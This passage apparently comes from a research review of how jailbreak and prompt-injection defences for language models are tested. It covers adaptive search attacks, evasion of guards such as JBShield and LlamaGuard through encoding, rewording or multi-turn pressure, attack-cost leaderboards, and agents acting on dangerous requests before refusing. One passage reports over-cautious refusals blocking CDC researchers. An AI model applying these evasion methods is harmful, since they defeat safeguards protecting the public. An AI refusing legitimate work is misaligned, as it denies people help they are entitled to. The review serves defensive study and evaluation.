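Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They usually tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper, so the attacker's task differed between defences. For example, attackers had to obtain harmful answers from a model protected by circuit breakers, but only had to make StruQ's model print a chosen phrase.

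The study tested only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injections. It therefore gives much more direct evidence about injections, though the two problems have much in common.

The underlying model also made a large difference. The table gives some of the search program's results on AgentDojo. The first four columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for GPT-5 Mini. Query counts are medians for the scenarios in which the program succeeded.

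| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
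| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who relied on the static test would have found no weakness. Spotlighting seemed to help GPT-5 Mini but made almost no difference to Gemini. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

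The study also left out defences that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions planted in that text cannot change the plan, so the attacks would have failed in most scenarios by design. Nasr and colleagues note that this approach suits only some tasks, because many agents have to decide what to do next based on what they read.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

More defence papers now report adaptive tests, but the tests they call adaptive vary widely in strength. *SelfGrader* (2026) counts TAP as adaptive because it responds to the target's replies. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) runs PAIR on the defended model as its adaptive test. Neither paper redesigned the attack to exploit the particular weaknesses of its defence, which is close to the habit that Tramèr and colleagues criticised in 2020.

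Even this weaker kind of test can change the results considerably. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first sent each of 300 HarmBench requests once, then let an attacking model make up to ten attempts, with the target's replies as feedback. Their own layered defence combines Spotlighting, a safety reminder and a check in which the model reviews its own response. The table's last two columns give the defence success rate, calculated from their results.

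| Model | Defence | Attack success, static | Attack success, ten attempts | DSR, static | DSR, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 40% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 63% | 66% |
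| Llama 3.1 8B | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 68% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 82% | 75% |

On Llama, the self-reminder and Spotlighting did not differ meaningfully on the static test. When attackers had ten attempts, they succeeded almost twice as often against Spotlighting as against the self-reminder. Someone choosing between the two from the static scores could easily have picked Spotlighting, the weaker defence.

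The attack success rates alone overstate how much protection was lost, because they also rose on the undefended models. In both tests, the self-reminder blocked about the same share of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Llama. On Qwen, that share fell substantially for every defence. The layered defence also raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that look harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

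Bayoumi and colleagues then tested whether reading the replies helped the attacker. They repeated the Qwen test on 100 requests and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The attacker succeeded on 41 requests against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. Most of the increase over the static test therefore came from extra attempts, although 100 requests are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the replies. A toolkit could measure much of this increase just by allowing more queries.

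In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of HarmBench's plain requests from 26% to 3% and of stored attack prompts from 26% to 8%. But AutoDAN-Turbo, which refines its prompts against the defended system, succeeded 98% of the time with or without the guard.

Le and colleagues' own defence keeps learning during use. After each harmful response, a judge identifies what went wrong, and the system writes a rule to apply to similar requests. This cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate to 18% on DeepSeek and 10% on Kimi K3, though the Kimi K3 result was only slightly better than the best competing defence's 12%. The attacks responded to the defence but were not designed to exploit its memory. They acknowledge that planted experiences can compromise agents that learn in this way.

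Derya and Sunar designed an attack specifically for JBShield, a defence that checks for two warning signs in a model's internal values and blocks a prompt only if both are present. JBShield's developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even for a version of GCG they had modified to evade it. Derya and Sunar's attack succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% in the strongest setting. They then built a replacement defence that compares signals from several layers of the model. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is promising, but they tested their own defence, as JBShield's developers had.

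A defence can also hold up against one kind of attack but not another. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its attack process against the final version of its guard for AI agents. The guard cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 43% to 8%, but attacks on the integrity of an agent's specification still succeeded 43% of the time, down from 53%.

The strongest results of 2026 came from rules that attackers cannot make a model ignore. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that kept developing new strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. The only defence with no leaks, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers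 failed to authorise an action in all 12 attempts, even with inside knowledge of the system.

These methods work because a program can check for a particular secret or permission. They help much less against jailbreaks, because a harmful answer can take countless forms.

### What a fixed library can still show

A fixed library is still useful because an old prompt that works on a defended model reveals a real weakness, which anyone with the prompt could exploit. The success rates from such a library, including those in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

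Running the same attacks on each new version of a system also catches regressions, such as Fable 5.1's greater vulnerability to PAP. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence must pass non-adaptive tests, but consider these tests of very limited use on their own.

Adding successful adaptive attacks to the library only partly solves the problem. Bayoumi and colleagues collected 664 attacks that had beaten a defended model. Only 7% of those that had worked on Qwen also worked when replayed on Llama with the same defence. An attack tailored to one system may be a weak test of another, so the library also needs programs that can generate new attacks against the system under test.

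### How large a budget is realistic?

As is standard in security research, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence an attacker can break with a day on a GPU cluster isn't secure in the way a good cipher is.

Ordinary users might not be able to match the study's 100% result. A provider can suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests, and a casual user may give up after a few refusals. Some of the attackers in the study also had information that ordinary users lack. The search program received the filters' confidence scores, and the attack on circuit breakers used the probabilities that the model assigned to harmful text.

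But most of the defences would still have failed against an attacker with a smaller budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program took a median of 13 to 46 queries to succeed for the first time, depending on the defence, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. People with limited information also broke every defence in the competition. In Bayoumi and colleagues' test, ten attempts at one request took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

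A defence that can be broken can still make attacks harder. In one competition task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But in another task, submissions to Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (44%) than without it (29%). Nasr and colleagues consider filters a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

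The effort needed to develop an attack can also be misleading, because later attackers may not have to repeat it. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a partial break of an image defence that took an expert two and a half hours, starting from first reading the code. Once someone has published such an attack, others can reuse it in much less time. A developer who relies on attacks requiring a lot of effort therefore needs to know how much effort each further success takes, as well as the first, and whether a single success would do serious harm.

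## How deployed models are tested

Most research benchmarks test a fixed model, often one small enough to run on a researcher's own machine. Outside testers reach a deployed model such as Gemini or Claude through the company's programming interface, which may include filters that they can't see and that the company can change at any time. Their results therefore describe the model and any filters together, as they were on the day of the test.

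The requests differ too. A fair comparison between companies needs requests that all of them want to refuse, so testers often focus on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, created *ClearHarm* partly to avoid the ambiguous requests in earlier test sets.

### Open-source tools and regression tests

The table covers four tools that developers can use on their own systems. The details come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison based on each project's code, documentation and announcements.

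| Tool | Owner | Main use | Latest release as of 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks | 16 October |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripting multi-turn attacks in Python | 4 September |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing a complete application whenever its code changes | 25 October |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | General evaluations of models and agents | 7 November |

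A developer can point garak at a model and run its ready-made attacks with little preparation. PyRIT takes more work because a security team writes its own scripts, but this lets the team control each turn of a long attack. Inspect is a general testing framework in which the user combines a set of requests, a method for getting answers and a scorer. Promptfoo fits most easily into ordinary software development, where it can run alongside other automatic checks on each new version.

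These tools are useful for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For example, before loosening an input filter that rejects too many harmless questions, a team runs a set of attacks and harmless prompts and saves every result. After the change, it runs the same prompts with the same settings and judge, and looks for attacks that have started to work and harmless prompts that the system still rejects.

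Comparing results prompt by prompt is more informative than comparing average success rates. With 200 attacks, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% is two extra successes, which could easily be chance. Rerunning the prompts whose results changed helps separate real regressions from random variation.

The team also has to keep the test set up to date. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak that red-teamers find into a template for later tests. Promptfoo's *Multi-Turn Guardrail Degradation*, an entry in its database of known weaknesses, recommends recording how far a model complies in each round of a conversation. In one example, GPT-5.2 firmly refused to write a phishing email, so a test that stopped after the first answer would have recorded a pass, but the model wrote the email in the next round after the attacker gave the request a more innocent purpose.

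Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found large differences between single-turn and multi-turn results across 15 closed models. GPT-5.4 failed against 2.74% of single-turn attacks but 24.68% of multi-turn ones. Amazon's three Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones, so a tester can't estimate multi-turn results by applying a standard correction to single-turn results. The success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. A team that changes a filter and a reasoning setting together won't know which one caused a change in the score.

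### How FAR.AI tested four models

A company's own regression tests show whether its system has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compares models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues started with 67 known techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something such as a persona or a claim of authority, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,500 of them, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. All 1,500 were static, because running an adaptive search for every request would have cost too much.

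The test set had 360 requests, 72 in each of five risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and half were less technical but openly harmful. To save money, the team tested each attack in three stages:

1. They tried it on eight requests in each area and kept it for that area if at least four succeeded.
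2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests in the area and again required half to succeed.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

The table shows the results. The average cost is the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one |
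|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. For Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert's attacks worked best in the same risk areas as the random ones, so a low-effort random search was a good guide to where each model was weak.

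The conditions were nearly the same for all four models. In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a medium reasoning setting, while Grok and Gemini had a high one. A higher setting usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the jailbreaks.

The judge is a bigger concern because it missed many real jailbreaks. It counted a response as a jailbreak only if the response passed three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. On 600 responses labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, rising to 33% for biology. These misses may partly explain why no universal biological jailbreaks were found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini. If the 33% rate applied equally to every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below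 the 75% threshold. The rate must vary between attacks, though, because ten expert attacks passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3.

This doubt applies less to the results for the strongest models. People checked 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no real jailbreaks.

### What the dollar figures mean

An average cost treats ten versions of one trick as ten separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. It has roughly this form:

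cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

The estimate gives less weight to near-duplicates and assumes that the attacker tests each attack on eight requests, then makes about 100 attempts only with the promising ones. The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the four areas where the team found any. FAR.AI's headline that both models could be jailbroken for under $300 is therefore true of the average cost, but not of this estimate for Gemini.

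The choice of measure also changes which area looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cyber and calls it the model's weakest area, but in the second estimate cyber was the most expensive of Grok's four broken areas. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that obtained harmful information in every area, although the full results include no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

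FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. Grok and Gemini have the same lower limit for biology. The figure is a statistical bound, not a measured price. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, and FAR.AI converts that rate into a minimum cost. A larger test with no successes would raise the minimum even if the models stayed the same.

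The price per attempt is based on what the company charges to use the model, so a more expensive model looks more secure even if the same attacks work on it. The formula leaves out labour and the cost of replacing banned accounts, and it applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The amounts also depend heavily on how the attacker tests. Changing the size of the first test moved Gemini's median cost from $285 to $3,300. However, none of the changes Timm and colleagues tried altered the ranking, so it is more reliable than the dollar figures.

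Cost is most informative for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has found one can reuse it on new requests for very little.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined. The standard requires only protection that other developers have already achieved with publicly described defences, including separate filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and classifiers that use its internal activations.

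Failing the test is clear evidence that a model's safeguards are behind those of its competitors, but passing is much weaker evidence of security, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and the leaderboard samples only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not as hard as it could be.

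*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a common standard when they buy AI systems.

### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, collects new attacks from people through public competitions. Participants attack models without knowing which ones they are. Gray Swan has run 19 of these competitions since September 2024 and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. One competition, run with the UK AI Security Institute, produced 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025).

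Attacks from these competitions feed into Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in early December 2026 had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Two of the benchmarks measure how often single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks get help with chemical or biological weapons on a single attempt. These are the results for three models from November:

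| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These single-attempt rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on at least 75% of requests in an area, so a model could have no universal jailbreaks and still fail sometimes.

The latest competition ran from 16 to 27 November. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 broke at least one model. A small group of testers might therefore have found nothing and concluded that a model was secure.

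*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk from Gray Swan, argues that competitions also provide the adaptive attacks that fixed benchmarks such as HarmBench lack. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells testing and protection to AI companies, but results from Nasr and colleagues support it. However, once Gray Swan stores the successful attacks and runs them on a later model, those attacks no longer adapt either.

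### Refusals and useful answers in one score

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis combines the company's own test of refusals under attack with versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless requests of the same type, with more weight on refusals.

Refusing harmless requests can do real damage. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. A single score can hide this problem. If the score gives more weight to refusals, a cautious model that turns away many scientists could score as well as a more balanced one, so a buyer needs to see both rates.

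The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including weapons, cyberattacks and threats to child safety. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers. This is realistic because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out, but a closed model may score better because of its filters rather than better training.

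### Agents that act before they refuse

A model that can use tools may do harm before it writes an answer. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena, a company known for ranking chatbots by users' votes and separate from Gray Swan's competitions, tested this in December 2026. Arena ran 15 open-weight models as agents in an isolated environment and gave them 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, each five times.

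On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. When a model began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it first responded in words. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before refusing. A judge that read only the final message would have missed those actions.

Repeated tries raised the average compliance rate to 28.8% of requests. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of requests. If it had been 44.2% likely to comply with each request on every try, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some requests consistently.

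### Public and private attack sets

Anyone can repeat a test that uses a public attack set and check that the requests are harmful. But developers can also train on the set, and it stops distinguishing between models once most of them do well. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped WildGuardTest from another of its indexes in November for that reason. It also raised the share of private data in that index from 25% to 45% to make cheating harder.

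Companies often block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues usually kept the technique and wrote a new prompt. This tests a model's resistance to a type of attack better than replaying old prompts would.

Private sets avoid these problems, but outsiders can't check the requests, the judge or the choice of attacks. For example, two commercial rankings disagree about GPT-5.4. 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, based on attacks that researchers submitted, rates it as the riskiest model, with 492 successful attacks in 1,385 attempts (36%). F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank it fourth most secure. Readers can't tell which attacks or settings caused the difference. Rankings may agree more on the most and least secure models. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, in line with FAR.AI's results.

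A private test can also change while the models stay the same. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models lost 10 to 18 points from one of F5's monthly rankings to the next. Their weights are public and fixed, so the likely causes are new attacks, different scoring or a change in the models' hosting.

Scale Labs runs FORTRESS with both public and private prompts, which lets a tester compare a model's results on the two sets. A model that does much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult private ones was probably trained on the public prompts or very similar ones.

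### Services that change during a test

Tests of closed models are harder to repeat because the models' safeguards can change without notice. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that companies were modifying their safeguards. Two teams running the same test a week apart could therefore get different results even if neither made a mistake.

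Testing can change the system being tested, a concern CASCADE raises. If a company tightens the filters on an account during a run, later attacks face stronger defences than earlier ones, so the order of the attacks can affect their ranking. Repeating a few prompts at the start and end of a run would help reveal this, and shuffling the attacks would spread the effect more evenly.

Independent testers also risk losing their accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that trying to obtain harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies. Companies often exclude jailbreaks from the legal protection they offer people who report ordinary security flaws. A tester can get permission from the company, but may then have to sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents publication.

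### Shared tests and the laboratories' own red teams

AI companies combine outside tests with their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how internal teams assess a model's dangerous abilities and then its safeguards, and how outside assessors check or add to their findings. In 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.6 included GPT-Red, its trained attacker.

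Outside testers bring attacks that the company's own team may not have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan, which runs a competition platform for prompt injections and biological-weapons jailbreaks; FAR.AI, which tests complete safeguard systems; and the US and UK government institutes. FAR.AI found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

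Some of these results appear in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan also offers the same companies an ongoing supply of attacks for training and designing filters. If a company trains on those attacks, similar ones from Gray Swan are no longer an independent test.

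A system card describes a model only at launch. In 2025, OpenAI set up a Safety Evaluations Hub to update some of the figures, including jailbreak results, according to *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* in Tom's Guide. Readers often learn only what the company allows about outside tests. The Future of Life Institute's list includes evaluators who could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and others whose findings the company summarised itself.

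## Whether one framework can both measure and improve robustness

A company that sells attacks for training and also sells tests has to keep the two apart, and so does anyone who uses one toolkit for both jobs. Several projects present their library as a single framework for evaluating and improving models. That can mean at least four things:

- **Shared code:** attacks, defences and judges fit one programming interface.
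- **Shared scoring:** everyone uses the same harmful requests, judge and settings.
- **Shared attack data:** the prompts that test a model also go into its training.
- **One loop:** the results of each test decide what the model trains on next.

A framework can include both evaluation and defence training without connecting them. Zhang and colleagues describe AISafetyLab as a framework for "evaluation and improvement", and it includes three training methods, but its design has no step that feeds successful attacks back into training. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes a complete loop in which GPT-4o extracts ideas from jailbreak papers, an attacking model called the Meta-Attacker uses them to produce attacks, and a defender is trained to resist those attacks. After its first round of training, the Meta-Attacker succeeded 73% of the time against a model with circuit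 breakers and 57% of the time against one with latent adversarial training.

Those two figures are fair tests because neither model had trained against the Meta-Attacker, as its own defender does.

A robustness test becomes unreliable when training and the final measurement use the same prompts, attack methods or judge. Sharing code or scoring rules doesn't cause this problem by itself.

### The case for one framework

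Mazeika and colleagues argue for developing attacks and defences together because the main practical use of red teaming is to fix a model before release. They also compared six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no link between size and robustness within a family but large differences between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. A developer who wants to know which training choices help therefore needs results from the same attacks on many differently trained models, which a shared framework can supply.

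Zhang and colleagues stress two practical benefits: comparable results and less time spent rebuilding each other's methods.

*TeleAI-Safety* criticises earlier projects for an "imbalanced integration" of attacks, defences and evaluation methods. By its account, HarmBench covers many models but neglects defences, AISafetyLab has many defences but tests few models, and PandaGuard has many attacks and defences but few ways to judge the results. It also objects that frameworks for designing tests are separate from benchmarks that produce comparable scores, so a company that wants both has to maintain two sets of tools.

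### What the counts show

The table gives the number of attacks and defences in five libraries and the number of models each project tested. The figures come from *TeleAI-Safety*'s review of earlier work and from Zhang and colleagues.

| Library | Attacks | Defences | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| HarmBench | 18 | 0 | 33 |
| AISafetyLab | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| PandaGuard | 19 | 12 | 49 |
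| TeleAI-Safety | 19 | 29 | 14 |

HarmBench scores zero for defences because the count covers only the defence modules that a library supplies. Its developers made the best-known case for developing attacks and defences together, and trained R2D2 to demonstrate it. The count doesn't measure whether work on attacks has led to better defences.

Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks and 20 defences in their survey, so a library with 29 defences and 19 attacks reverses the imbalance in the literature. Equal numbers would not make a library balanced either, because an attacker needs only one way through. It is more useful to check whether the library's attacks cover the ways each of its defences could fail.

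AISafetyLab has close to equal numbers of attacks and defences, but its results show that this doesn't guarantee a reliable test of robustness. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens the user's input, blocked every attempt by all 13 attacks and refused no more harmless prompts than the undefended model did (5.2%). But none of the 13 attacks was designed to get past it, and adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues aimed at it succeeded at least 90% of the time. Those attacks used prompt injections, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

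A count of defences can also include some that few people would want to use. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Erase-and-Check refused 99.6% of harmless prompts and RA-LLM refused 93.2%. RA-LLM had the lowest average attack success rate in *TeleAI-Safety*'s own comparison, which used the same target model, Vicuna-7B. The settings may have differed, but over-refusal probably explains part of that result.

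Using the number of judges as a measure has the same weakness. DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, still had a success rate of 40% against Safe Unlearning and 42% against a defence that has the model check itself. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the responses counted as successes were invented stories or repetitions of the question. Adding judges wouldn't help if they all accepted these responses as successes.

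### When a test becomes training data

Suppose a developer trains a model on some families of attack. Afterwards, attacks from those families succeed 5% of the time, and attacks from any other family succeed 35% of the time. These numbers are invented, but any library that reports an average would combine such different rates into one number.

With four trained families and one unseen family in the test, the average is:

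(4 × 5% + 1 × 35%) ÷ 5 = 11%

With one trained family and four unseen ones, it is:

(1 × 5% + 4 × 35%) ÷ 5 = 29%

The model is the same in both cases. A reader who compared its 11% average with a competitor's 20% on five unseen families would wrongly choose this model. If the developer then trained on the last unseen family, the average could fall to 5%, while attacks from the next new family might still succeed 35% of the time. Reports should therefore give separate figures for trained and unseen families.

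How well a real defence performs can depend just as heavily on the attacks in the test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B. A genetic search, which recombines sentences and keeps the most promising prompts, succeeded 74% of the time without a defence and 3% with a guard model. An attacking model that rewrites its own prompts got past the same guard 19% of the time, with one thirtieth of the search budget. A library that contained only the genetic search would not have revealed this weakness.

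Guard models often do worse on unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B on 100 unsafe requests. The model caught 72% of them in plain form, 50% when they were placed in a template, 20% when they were disguised as code and 12% when they were encoded in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger drop. He tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 he wrote for the study. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that public benchmark prompts may have leaked into the guards' training data.

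Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two sets differ in other ways. At least 500 of the public prompts were harmless, so a permissive guard could score well on them. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless. Many of the new prompts also presented a harmful request as business or research, a style that may be harder to detect.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, with a gap of only 6.5 points between its scores on the two test sets. But it was one of two guards that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. A guard can also have a small gap because it scores poorly on both sets, so a buyer would still need to see both scores.

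*GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, got a perfect score on a benchmark that shares examples with public data. The paper calls for separate, audited test sets.

Training on a few families doesn't always leave a large gap. Obidov and colleagues trained AttentionSwitch, their defence that adjusts a model's attention heads, on one kind of harmful prompt at a time. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% when trained on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts together. Training on the human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.3%, and GCG prompts alone gave 97.2%. In every case, it refused between 10% and 12% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. By contrast, the Llama 2 model in *WildTeaming at Scale* gained little protection against jailbreaks from training on plain requests. The size of the gap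 evidently depends on the defence, so a tester has to measure it each time.

### Holding out families of attack

The most direct way to measure the gap is to leave a whole family out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) shows how this works for attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. The study has four families of attack and repeats the experiment once for each:

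1. It removes one family from both the training data and the validation data, which developers use to choose settings.
2. It divides the other families into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
3. It splits the harmless prompts three ways, so that none appears in more than one set.
4. It tests the finished detector on the missing family and on the unused harmless prompts.

Removing an attack family from validation matters as much as removing it from training, because a developer who uses an attack to set a detector's threshold has fitted the defence to that attack.

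The detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing families on average, with no false alarms. However, these families all have the same goal and may leave similar traces in a prompt. The test would be harder if the missing family worked in a very different way.

It isn't obvious what counts as a separate family of attacks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that adversarial training often fails against new jailbreaks. On their project page, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues argue that most new jailbreaks recombine a common set of techniques, or "skills". They built a dictionary of these skills, used it to reconstruct attacks it wasn't built from, and trained models on varied combinations of these skills. If they are right, an attack with a new name can still use only skills that a defence was trained on. Such an attack would be a weak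 test of generalisation, although success against it would be useful in practice.

A fixed classification makes the claim easier to check. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards, into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Each attack belongs only to the mechanism it mainly relies on. A developer could hold out a category and state exactly what was missing from training, though attacks that combine several mechanisms would still cross the classification's boundaries.

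Another option is to finish the defence first and add attacks later. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded jailbreaks against models that read images, added four of its 11 attacks six and a half weeks after starting the set. The defence's prompts were already fixed by then, so nobody could have tuned the defence to those four attacks.

All four late attacks used images, while five of the original seven used text, so a difference between old and new attacks could have come from the format. The researchers so compared image attacks only with other image attacks, and their main result held for eight of ten pairings of guard and target model. They also removed one attack at a time and found that the result for the full set depended on a single attack. Any benchmark with only a few attack families could have the same problem, and leaving out each family in turn is an easy way to check for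 it.

### Separate requests and separate judges

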